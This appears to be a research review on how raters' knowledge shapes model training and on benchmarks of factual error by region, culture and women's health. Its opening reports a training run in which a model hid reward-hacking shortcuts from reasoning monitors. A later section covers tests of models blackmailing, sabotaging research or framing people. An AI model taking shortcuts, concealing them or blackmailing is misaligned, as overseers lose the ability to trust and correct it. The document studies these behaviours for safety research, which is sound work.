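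Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google didn't use for any product. During training, the model's use of words related to shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

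In a comparable run that no longer scored the reasoning, the model kept using such words at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is probably why it stopped using them in the other run. Google cited the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Raters who lack knowledge might not recognize a wrong date, but they could notice if the model wrote in its reasoning that the date was a guess. If they marked the answer down for that, the model might learn to stop mentioning its guesses instead of making fewer of them. Google's run didn't test this, and its penalty targeted shortcuts rather than factual uncertainty.

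Models' written reasoning may become less useful as a check. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

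A company can't have an expert check every answer, so it matters what a model learns from the answers people can check. The best evidence on this concerns models' conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional situations that gave them a reason to.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misconduct in the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations so similar to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of the model's behaviour.

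A different set of examples generalized better. In these, the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself had no temptation to resist. They improved the test result as much as a 28 times larger set of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that it helps to teach a model why some actions are better than others, as well as what to do.

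The researchers attribute what went wrong with Claude 4 to a gap in its safety training. Almost all of that training took place in ordinary chats, which didn't prepare the model well for situations in which it could use tools such as email. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training chats and varied the instructions more, the model's behaviour improved faster, even though it never needed the tools in those chats.

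Later that year, Lindsey was less optimistic, saying that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the success of the advice examples, but it suggests that such success is hard to achieve broadly.

The documents a model is trained on before alignment training can also affect what carries over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on those documents. This fits Lang and colleagues' proof that several standards can match the same ratings perfectly. It also means developers have some influence over which standard a model learns.

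The advice examples worked, but having 98% sensible users in the therapy experiment didn't. A likely reason is that the therapy experiment rewarded harmful advice to easily influenced users, while nothing in the training Kutasov and colleagues describe rewarded misconduct in the untested situations. They say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating.

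Whether a model bluffs about a topic like Hawaiian history therefore depends partly on how often the topic comes up in feedback training. If it almost never does, honesty learned on other topics may carry over. But if it comes up often and raters approve confident mistakes, training rewards bluffing about it.

### Training with better-informed judges

In the reading task, Wen and colleagues' correctness reward comes close to a test of better-informed raters, because people who had time to check the passage had determined the correct answers. But the reward caught every wrong choice, and real experts would miss some, so the gain in accuracy is closer to an upper limit on what better-informed raters could achieve.

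Kutasov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how a judge's quality affects training. The examples that reduced misconduct from 22% to 15% had been filtered by an LLM judge, which removed any in which the AI gave in to temptation. When they instead selected examples with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, the results were even worse. They believe that this reward model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. If they're right, a judge's lack of understanding weakened the training even though the subject was ethics, about which there is plenty of text.

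In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the trained model's misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The same model drafted and reviewed the conversations, so the improvement didn't require a more capable judge. It may have come from the constitution, from a second attempt at the answer, or from both.

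This is mildly encouraging for subjects with few experts, because a good reference text might make an ordinary reviewer more useful. But someone has to write an accurate text first. Anthropic could write its own constitution, but only people who know the moʻolelo can judge whether a reference version is sound.

Improving the ratings might also have less effect than Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests. Google DeepMind researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from its initial training on text and from learning to imitate example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They warned against generalizing this to other models. If the finding also applies to factual accuracy, the subject knowledge of the people who write and select the example answers would matter more.

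Expert-written answers also carry a risk. Kutasov and colleagues taught a model new facts about Claude's constitution through either documents or chats containing the same information. In tests, models trained on the documents recalled the facts better and made things up less. The researchers suggest that when a model sees an AI assistant state facts the model doesn't know, it may learn that the assistant invents answers on that topic.

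If the same is true of history and culture, training a model on chats in which experts answer questions about little-known stories could make it more likely to make up answers about stories it hasn't seen. Training it first on reliable texts about the little-known stories should reduce that risk, because the experts' answers would then contain facts it had already learned.

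## Measured error rates by the people and places asked about

The training experiments show how raters' mistakes can affect a model, while benchmarks can measure how often finished models are wrong about particular people and places. Benchmarks work best for countries, because researchers can ask the same question about Norway and Niger and check both answers against the same kind of record.

### The same question about every country

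Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 national statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity. The World Bank publishes these figures for about 200 countries, which gave 2,225 questions per model. If a is the model's figure and b is the World Bank's, the error is:

error = |a − b| ÷ (the larger of a and b)

A perfect answer has an error of 0, and an answer of twice or half the true figure has an error of 0.5. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. Low-income countries had a higher average error than high-income countries by a similar factor. All 20 models showed a regional gap, and the 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income.

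The test covers nearly every country equally, regardless of how much text exists about it. But some of the statistics are easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" and be right without any information about the country. That can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was consistent across the 11 statistics. Moayeri and colleagues also left out the 11% of cases in which they couldn't extract a number, often because the model hadn't given a usable one. Their result therefore measures how wrong the models' answers were, not how often the models declined to answer.

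### News events and lists

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested nine newer models on events from 2015 to April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events in 22 countries. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, wrote questions from the news reports those lists cite and judged the answers. It agreed with a human judge on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the worst affected countries. Some of the models finished training in 2023, so their training data could not include the latest events. But when Almeida and colleagues counted only events before 2023, nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points, and the largest was 40.

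Accuracy was higher for countries with larger economies. Its rank correlation with GDP was 0.73, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both measures. The correlation with population was only 0.15. The study's abstract also reports a correlation above 0.7 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, but this holds only for questions in each country's own language. For questions in English, the correlation was 0.52.

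Newer models don't necessarily fill the gaps in older models' knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor GPT-4o overall, but only 2 points higher on events before 2023. Most of its advantage came from having more recent information about the news.

In 10 of the 16 countries where English isn't the main language, asking in the local language changed average accuracy by less than 3 points. The exceptions included Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, where accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and Tok Pisin. Local users in those two countries who ask about local news could get less accurate answers because of both the topic and the language.

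More recent models still do better on questions about some continents than others. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) has 9,045 questions that human annotators wrote from Wikipedia tables, each with a list of 3 to 10 items as its answer. One question is which songs by Bruno Mars received a certain award nomination in certain years. An answer gets full marks only if it includes every correct item and no wrong ones. GPT-5.4 did best among models answering without extended reasoning, scoring 36.5 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before answering, scored 60.7.

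Across the 34 models, scores were consistently lowest for Africa and Asia and highest for the Americas. Differences in wealth don't easily explain South America's high scores, or the low scores for Asia, which includes some of the world's largest economies. The South American result comes from a small sample, because 78% of the questions are about North America. The annotators also looked for popular topics, so a few questions about very famous subjects may have raised South America's score.

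### Why a country is a poor stand-in for a group

A test like *TiEBe* scores models by country, so it doesn't show how well they know marginalized groups within each country. A question about a moʻolelo, a Hawaiian story or history, would count towards the score for the United States, which is the highest. Canada, Australia and New Zealand are also in the test, and each has Indigenous peoples whose history rarely makes the national news. A model could score high on New Zealand and know almost nothing about Māori history. Country scores can also include questions about a country's most powerful people, such as the Congolese president.

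Testing smaller areas would help somewhat. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker) tested models at the county level, because most earlier work had covered whole countries or regions and little was known about models' very local knowledge. But a single county can contain several communities with very different amounts of written history.

The country results are still relevant because people in low-income countries, as a population, fit the definition of a marginalized group fairly well. They have little presence in the English-language publishing that models learn from. But the national figures can't show whether the same pattern holds for minorities within a country.

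### Igbo culture in English and Igbo

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo culture from community sources, and native speakers checked every one. The questions cover family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces.

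Eight models answered every question by choosing from four options, then answered 59 of the questions again in their own words. Most were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A native-speaking linguist graded the written answers. The table compares the two formats on those 59 questions.

| | Chose the right option | Gave a fully correct explanation |
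|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 2.3% |

No other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time. The multiple-choice questions may have been too easy. In one, the right answer is that a family shares its resources with the extended family first. A wrong option says that resources must be "strictly divided into equal individual portions" to promote "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard of the Igbo could probably rule that out.

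The models did badly on the written answers even when everything was in English. The linguist judged 4% of the English answers correct and classed 93% mainly as hallucinations (invented content). For six of the eight models, cultural accuracy scores didn't change significantly when the researchers switched from English prompts to ones that mixed English and Igbo. This is weak evidence that mixing the languages did no harm, because scores that start close to zero have almost no room to fall.

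Gemini's answers were more culturally accurate when the prompts used Igbo, with an average score out of 2 of 0.24 in English, 0.58 in the mixed prompts and 0.78 entirely in Igbo. The model apparently contains some information that it doesn't produce when asked in English. AfriqueQwen, a model trained specifically on African data, was no more culturally accurate than general models such as GPT-4o mini, so training on more text about Africa as a whole may do little to improve accuracy about one particular culture.

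Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini grade the other seven models' answers. Its scores for language quality matched the linguist's 90.9% of the time, but it scored cultural accuracy much too high. *JuICE* tests this weakness in LLM judges more fully.

These results come from a single human grader, and the study included no other culture for comparison. A French linguist might also have failed many answers about French funerals. So the study is good evidence that these models knew little about Igbo culture, but not that they knew less about it than about other cultures.

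### Two tests of women's health

Medical research has often left women out. Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* that clinical studies excluded pregnant women and women of child-bearing age for decades. If models have too little information about women's health, part of the reason may be that researchers didn't collect it.

For this benchmark, 17 clinicians, pharmacists and researchers asked 345 questions, each answered by one of 13 models, and then checked the answers. The final benchmark consists of 96 questions that a model got wrong. When all 13 models answered those 96, they failed about 60% of the time. GPT-5 did best, failing 46.9%.

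The benchmark includes only questions that some model had already failed, so its 60% figure isn't an error rate for women's health. Questions selected this way would produce a high figure on other topics too, such as car repair. The first round comes closer to an error rate, since the 96 questions kept are 27.8% of the 345. But that figure depends on judgement, because the experts had submitted 143 failures and reviewers at Lumos AI, the company behind the benchmark, removed 47 for reasons such as duplication or the lack of a real factual error.

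The second round also missed some errors because the evaluator marked an answer as a failure only if it repeated the original answer's mistake. Ignoring new mistakes lowers the 60% figure, while choosing questions that had already produced errors raises it, and there is no way to tell by how much.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 clinical scenarios, each aimed at a particular kind of failure, such as outdated guidelines or a wrong dose. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 72.1%, but only 35.5% of its answers reached the threshold for "correct". The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested and came second, although it didn't see which model had written each answer. A second LLM judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same rating (correct, partly correct or incorrect) only 51.6% of the time. The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order,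 though, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

*WHBench* is one of the few benchmarks that penalize omissions like those in ChatGPT's answer about Captain Cook. One criterion asks whether an answer takes account of social conditions that affect health, such as income and access to insurance. Models met it in only 0.7% to 19.1% of their answers, but avoided biased language in 78.0% to 92.9%. Training a model not to say something offensive seems much easier than getting it to mention what an outsider wouldn't think of.

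The first of those figures probably exaggerates the problem. Maurya and colleagues applied the same criteria to every scenario, including one that only asks for the diagnostic criteria for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. A doctor could answer that well without mentioning insurance. It would be useful to know how the clinicians' own reference answers, which averaged 94 words, would have scored.

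Both benchmarks show that models make serious mistakes about women's health. Neither includes a matching set of questions about men's health or general medicine, so they don't show whether models make more serious mistakes about women's health than about other areas of medicine.

### Comparing groups within one country

None of these benchmarks compares a minority with the majority in the same country. A good test would compare questions on topics with similar amounts of text about them. For biographies, researchers could pair men with women, or members of different ethnic groups, who have equally long encyclopedia entries. If models still made more mistakes about one group, a lack of text could not easily explain the difference. For disability, researchers could compare questions about benefits for disabled workers with questions about other benefits. For Indigenous history, they could pair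 questions about two sides of one event, such as what Cook's crew did in Hawaiʻi and what happened to the crew.

Race-based medical claims would test whether models repeat common errors, rather than whether they miss rare facts. For years, US laboratories adjusted their estimates of kidney function according to whether a patient was Black. Kidney specialists recommended dropping the adjustment in 2021, but plenty of older medical text still contains it, and a model can learn it from there. More text of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, but a rater who knew the current guidelines could. Errors like this would therefore be a good place to look for an effect of raters' knowledge. *WHBench* has a few scenarios that involve race, including one about egg freezing for a 36-year-old Black woman, but too few to give a separate error rate.

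### When the model has the right document

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) collected 600 news statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate on statements from Africa and the Middle East. If this gap exists because the models lack the facts, giving them the facts should close it, and the dataset makes it possible to check.

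The same group then tested three newer models in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025). They asked each model to label every statement "true", "false" or "unclear". The model received the statement alone, could look things up on Wikipedia, or received the article the statement came from, which for false statements was a fact-check by the news agency AFP.

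The first three rows below show how many points lower accuracy was for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East than for North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. The other rows give the number of verdicts out of 600.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the statement alone | 19.3 | 14.3 | 13.7 |
| Gap with Wikipedia | 19.0 | 29.0 | 16.3 |
| Gap with the article | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
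| Wrong verdicts, statement alone | 26 | 42 | 100 |
| "Unclear", statement alone | 184 | 49 | 7 |
| Wrong verdicts, Wikipedia | 7 | 24 | 95 |
| "Unclear", Wikipedia | 396 | 285 | 24 |

When given the fact-check article, all three models were more than 98% accurate overall and at least 97% accurate in every region. So they could read about Africa as well as they could read about Europe, but lacked the information without the article. If feedback training had taught them to prefer a familiar error, part of the regional gap might have remained even with the article, but almost none did. However, this was an easy test, because the article more or less contained the verdict. A model that can copy a verdict from a fact-check might still repeat a familiar error when writing a page of Hawaiian history.

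In a similar experiment in *ListQA*, giving nine models the Wikipedia page each question came from raised their scores by 34 to 65 points. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran don't break down that gain by continent, so the result doesn't show whether the regional gap closed.

Wikipedia helped the models much less than the right article did. Coelho and colleagues conclude that it widened the regional gap, which is true of Claude and Llama but not of GPT-4o. The study counts "unclear" as a wrong answer. With Wikipedia, Claude answered "unclear" 285 times and gave an actually wrong verdict only 24 times. Even if all 24 were about the poorer-scoring regions, they would account for 8 points of the 29-point gap, so at least 21 points came from "unclear" answers.

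An answer of "unclear" is less useful than a correct one, but it doesn't mislead the user. Llama's gap came mostly from wrong answers. It answered "unclear" only 7 times when given the statement alone, and it accepted 89 of the 300 false statements as true, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. All three models were trained on vast collections of web text, yet they responded very differently when they lacked a fact. Scarce text can explain why a model lacks a fact, but it doesn't as easily explain why one model then answers "unclear" and another answers wrongly. The difference might come from feedback training, though the models also differ in size and training text.

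The statements may also vary in difficulty. Mirza and colleagues balanced the number of true and false statements in each region, but a false rumour about a US president is probably better known than one about a district official in Kenya. That would be another effect of fame, and it is consistent with the models lacking information.

### How much scarcity can explain

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effect of scarcity more directly. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others had fewer than 50. An automated system then checked whether the references were real and their details correct. For 16 models whose size was known, the researchers fitted this formula:

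quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model and S is the number of published works on the topic. The fitted numbers α, β and γ set how much each factor matters. Because of the logarithms, moving a topic up by one step takes ten times as many works. The function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, and flattens out towards both ends.

Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation in quality. The remaining 40% could be due to almost anything, including chance. The study didn't measure anything about raters, so its results don't show whether they affect quality.

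Because of this flattening, the formula gives extra published work nearly three times as much effect on a model with a quality of 0.5 as on one with a quality of 0.1 or 0.9. Gaps between topics should therefore be largest for models of middling quality, since a very weak model can look fair by getting everything wrong and a very strong one gets nearly everything right. The gaps should narrow as models improve, provided that even the rare topics get close to the top of the scale.

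The method may exaggerate the effect of scarcity. Smith and colleagues counted the works on each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and their checking system also searched OpenAlex, along with Google Scholar and other indexes. If a model cites a real report that none of these indexes contains, the system can't confirm it and gives it less credit. Such indexes tend to miss local reports about small communities.

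### What the tests leave out

A benchmark can only measure errors on the questions it contains. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, checked all of them and found 362 about the Global South. Of these, 128 were about Colombia, and 117 of those asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. They traced these 117 to a single contributor.

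Nearly a third of the benchmark's questions about the Global South ask for one kind of date in one country, Colombia. Without Colombia, the Global South makes up 5.4% of the benchmark. Because the share is so small, the overall score can hide poor accuracy on these questions. If a model were 20 points less accurate on all 362 Global South questions, including those about Colombia, than on the rest, its overall score would be only about 1.7 points lower than if it did equally well on everything.

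A town's official founding date usually comes from a colonial or government record, and people may have lived there long before. A model can answer a question about a founding date correctly and still repeat the view that the town's history began with that record.

The audit's scoring doesn't support the stronger claim in its abstract that every SimpleQA question requires checking against English-language archives. Every question scored 1, defined as "Primarily English; alternatives exist", rather than 2, which means that only English archives can answer the question. The evidence is that the questions are in English and that 99% of the links supplied with them lead to English-language pages. This shows where the question writers looked, but doesn't establish that the answers can't be found elsewhere. Spanish-language sources in Colombia surely record when Colombian towns were founded, and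 72 of the links lead to Spanish Wikipedia pages about those towns.

Some of the audit's other figures are also doubtful. Zahra and colleagues report that questions about the Global South have a higher average "deficit", their measure of cultural narrowness, than questions about the Global North. But the averages they give are 0.83 for the Global North and 0.66 for questions about no particular place. Both are impossible if every question scores at least 1, as they state elsewhere. Perhaps the comparison left out the scale on which every question scored 1. The counts of Colombian questions don't depend on these scores.

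Other benchmarks have similar gaps in coverage. *TiEBe* has 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom and 59 in English about Papua New Guinea, because Wikipedia editors had listed far more British events with usable sources. The events listed for Papua New Guinea may be its best-known ones, in which case the true difference in error rates is wider than the measured one. Outsiders can also write questions that don't fit the place they ask about. Uzor and colleagues point to an earlier cultural benchmark that asked about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

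Oral knowledge is even harder to include in a benchmark. If a community passes on several versions of a story by word of mouth, there may be no written source to check an answer against and no single right version. A benchmark that needs one indisputable answer will leave the story out, so a model's mistakes about it won't lower its score.

Chatbot Arena relies on users' votes, so it needs no reference answers. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a public collection of its data. Of these, 458 (76.3%) were in English, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. The researchers compare the English share with an estimate that English speakers make up 25.9% of internet users.

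This affects training as well as testing, because one of the reward models Wen and colleagues used was trained on Arena votes. But the language of a conversation is weak evidence of what the user knows. Many people in Nigeria and India use chatbots in English, and someone who writes in Hindi may know nothing about the history of a minority in India. The sample can't show whether the people who voted on an answer about Ethiopia knew enough about the country to spot a mistake.

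## Experiments on which raters notice errors

Researchers could measure the knowledge gap directly by showing the same wrong answers to people who know a subject and people who don't. Existing experiments do only part of this. Some compare native speakers with LLM judges. Others compare members of a group with everyone else, but usually on whether something is offensive rather than whether it is accurate.

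### Cultural mistakes that LLM judges miss

*JuICE* compares native speakers with LLM judges on 1,050 long answers to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice. The 44 native speakers had each spent at least half their life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two LLM judges separately marked anything in each answer that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. The native speakers then checked each other's findings and those of the LLMs. The researchers kept the 7,470 errors that every human checker accepted.

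They then tested ten models as judges, using three measures:

precision = flagged passages that match a listed error ÷ all flagged passages

recall = listed errors the judge flagged ÷ all listed errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected 55% of the listed errors (recall), and 46% of what it flagged was on the list (precision). Its F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, was 0.51. Some of its other flags may have been real errors, because the list leaves out anything the human checkers disagreed about.

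A judge can have high accuracy and still miss most errors. When the judges had to say whether individual sentences contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but caught only 24% of the sentences that contained one. Most sentences had no errors, so a judge could be right about most of them by approving nearly everything.

The judges did best on language mistakes and facts they could check. The table gives the range for the six judges with the highest F1 scores.

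| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36–72% |
| Wrong facts about a culture | 38–69% |
| Wrong associations, such as jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia | 25–55% |
| Cultural concepts made too broad or too narrow | 28–47% |
| Missing cultural context | 19–31% |

One AI answer stated that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The researchers ran an older kind of automatic check on it, which compares answers with documented customs. The answer passed because garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, and the claim seemed to fit that custom. The Korean raters marked it as wrong because, as far as they knew, Korean desserts don't use black garlic this way. One bakery that does so would prove them wrong, but someone who had never lived in South Korea would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

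The two models that helped compile the list are closely related to some of the judges, which may have given those judges an advantage. The researchers therefore also looked only at the errors that people had found, and no judge caught more than 48% of them.

The native speakers also missed errors. They found an average of 2.26 per answer, but the final list has about 7.1, so they must have overlooked many errors that they accepted after a model pointed them out. They may also have accepted some suggestions that weren't errors. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, reports that people tend to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion because disputing it takes more work.

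*JuICE* has no human outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether an American reading about South Korea would notice errors better or worse than Gemini. Researchers could easily test this by giving American readers the 150 English answers about South Korea in the data, which contain 1,009 known errors.

The researchers also warn against using the scores to compare how well judges understand different countries, because the errors differ in kind and difficulty. Subtler errors made up 69.7% of those people found in the American answers and 36.1% of those in the Bengali ones. Comparing two languages for the same country is safer. The raters agreed on 815 errors in the English answers about Bangladesh and 1,734 in the Bengali ones. Language mistakes made up about 60% of the errors people found in Bengali and probably account for much of the difference.

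When the researchers gave Google's Gemma 4 definitions and examples of each kind of error, its recall rose from 34% to 39%, but its precision fell from 60% to 52%. When they showed it only language mistakes and wrong facts, it got worse at catching four of the five subtler kinds of error. Human raters whom companies train on clear-cut mistakes might also miss subtler ones, though the experiment tested only models.

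### Confident wording hides factual errors

Human raters can also miss plain factual errors, especially when the answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively while summarizing news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

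The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers. The gap was wider for confident answers and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

This increases the reward for bluffing compared with the earlier invented example, where raters caught the same share of errors however the model worded them. If confident wording itself lowers the detection rate, raters give a confident-sounding model credit for its style and also catch fewer of its mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' data, more assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Factual errors lowered those ratings much less than refusing to answer did.

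The raters' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. The researchers sometimes paired a request with an answer to a different request. This made the answer irrelevant but did not make its facts any less true, yet crowdworkers marked it as less factual.

This experiment gives limited evidence about the effect of raters' knowledge because it didn't compare raters who knew a topic with raters who didn't. The researchers weren't experts on the topics, and they don't regard their own labels as strictly unbiased. They compared the number of errors each side reported, which isn't a detection rate, because two people can report the same number of errors in different answers. Many of the topics were also ordinary. One request was for a sloe gin recipe, which any of the crowdworkers could have looked up, but they may have lacked the time or motivation to check. Style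 seems likely to matter even more to raters who can't check an answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Raters who belong to the group

Several studies compare raters by background, mostly on whether online comments are offensive. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited US raters in three groups: African American, LGBTQ, and neither. Every group rated the same comments, many of which mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. The raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they rated content related to identity.

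Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because every rater had to score at least 75% on a screening test. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people out of that test, so raters didn't learn a correct answer for such examples from it.

Raters can differ because one of them lacks knowledge that someone could supply. A rater may not know that a phrase is an insult, or that a word that sounds hostile to outsiders is friendly within a community. But raters who understand a comment equally well can also disagree about whether it is offensive. Goyal and colleagues define toxic language as language likely to make someone leave a discussion, so whether a comment is toxic depends partly on who is in the discussion.

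The earlier studies they cite give mixed evidence on expertise. In one, amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to label content as racist or sexist when, by the activists' standard, it wasn't. In another, a program trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in a style associated with Black users as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in a style associated with white users. So experts' labels can be biased too.

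*Agree to Disagree?* asked crowdworkers about their experience and awareness of marginalization and compared how they labelled racism in texts. People who were affected by marginalization, or aware of it, labelled the texts in systematically different ways. People can learn about marginalization without experiencing it, so if awareness explains most of the difference, a company could train its raters instead of matching them to every group. The paper describes experience and awareness as causes of the difference, but researchers can't randomly assign experience of marginalization, so something else about the raters could be responsible.

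### Where insiders and outsiders agree

Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, held six workshops with 23 people about "erasure". Other researchers had defined the term to cover speech that denies a group exists, dismisses its needs or plays down its suffering. The participants' understanding of the term mostly matched this definition, but they also found gaps in it and cases where its boundaries were unclear.

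People can agree on a definition of erasure more easily than they can recognize a case of it. Someone could accept that playing down a group's suffering is erasure and still see nothing wrong with ChatGPT's answer about Captain Cook if they didn't know the history it left out.

Results are more mixed when people predict others' opinions. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people could estimate the share of women or men who would find an online comment toxic. People predicted the other sex's views less accurately than their own sex's, but the drop was smaller for men predicting women's views than for women predicting men's. This doesn't fit the common idea that less powerful groups understand more powerful ones better than the other way around.

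### Language models that stand in for a group

If members of a group are hard to recruit, a company might ask a language model to predict what they would think. Amin and colleagues tested this with 120 comments. At least 50 members of the relevant group had already said whether they found each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the group's average than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. The model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own answers.

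A model could be as accurate as the average of four women's answers and still be far from the true share of women who find a comment toxic. Suppose that share is 60%. One woman's yes or no amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%, with an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging four women's answers reduces this to 0.06, the same squared error as an estimate that is always wrong by about 24 percentage points.

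The models did worse on smaller groups. Amin and colleagues used a second dataset, in which more than 100 people had judged the safety of each conversation. The error of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rose steadily as the researchers asked about narrower groups, such as people of a particular race, sex and level of education. It was also generally higher for less common racial groups. Some of this increase may come from the data, because a narrow group might include only a few raters, and an average of so few answers is unreliable. But in the comment data, most models were also significantly worse than people at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

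Asking a model to reason first often made its estimates worse. The model tended to apply a general definition of toxicity instead of estimating how the group would react. In *Agree to Disagree?*, telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person also changed its labels, but didn't necessarily make them more accurate.

These estimates all concern opinions. A model might correctly predict how many Native Hawaiians would like a text about Māui even if it could not identify which Māui story the text retells.

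### Detecting invented answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

Some evidence suggests that errors are not always much harder to catch where a model does badly. Hallucination detectors are programs that estimate whether a model has invented an answer. Some read the model's internal activity, while others ask it the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

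The table shows average results on questions about capitals for a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Each score is the percent chance that the detector rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Some figures are approximate because they come from percentage changes.

| | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
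| Detector trained in the same language | 80 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Detector trained only in English | 80 | 54 | 56 | 52 |

The share of correct answers fell by about 60%, while the detector trained in the same language lost only about a third of its advantage over guessing. The models' internal activity apparently still contained signs of uncertainty in languages they handled badly. A detector trained only in English was nearly useless in the other three languages, so the method requires collecting right and wrong answers in each language.

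The result is weaker for harder questions. On multiple-choice questions about the humanities, a similar detector's score fell from 79 in English to about 62 in Bengali, while the models' accuracy fell from 66% to about 42%. Guessing would score 50 on the first measure and 25% on the second, so the detector and the models both lost close to 60% of their advantage over guessing.

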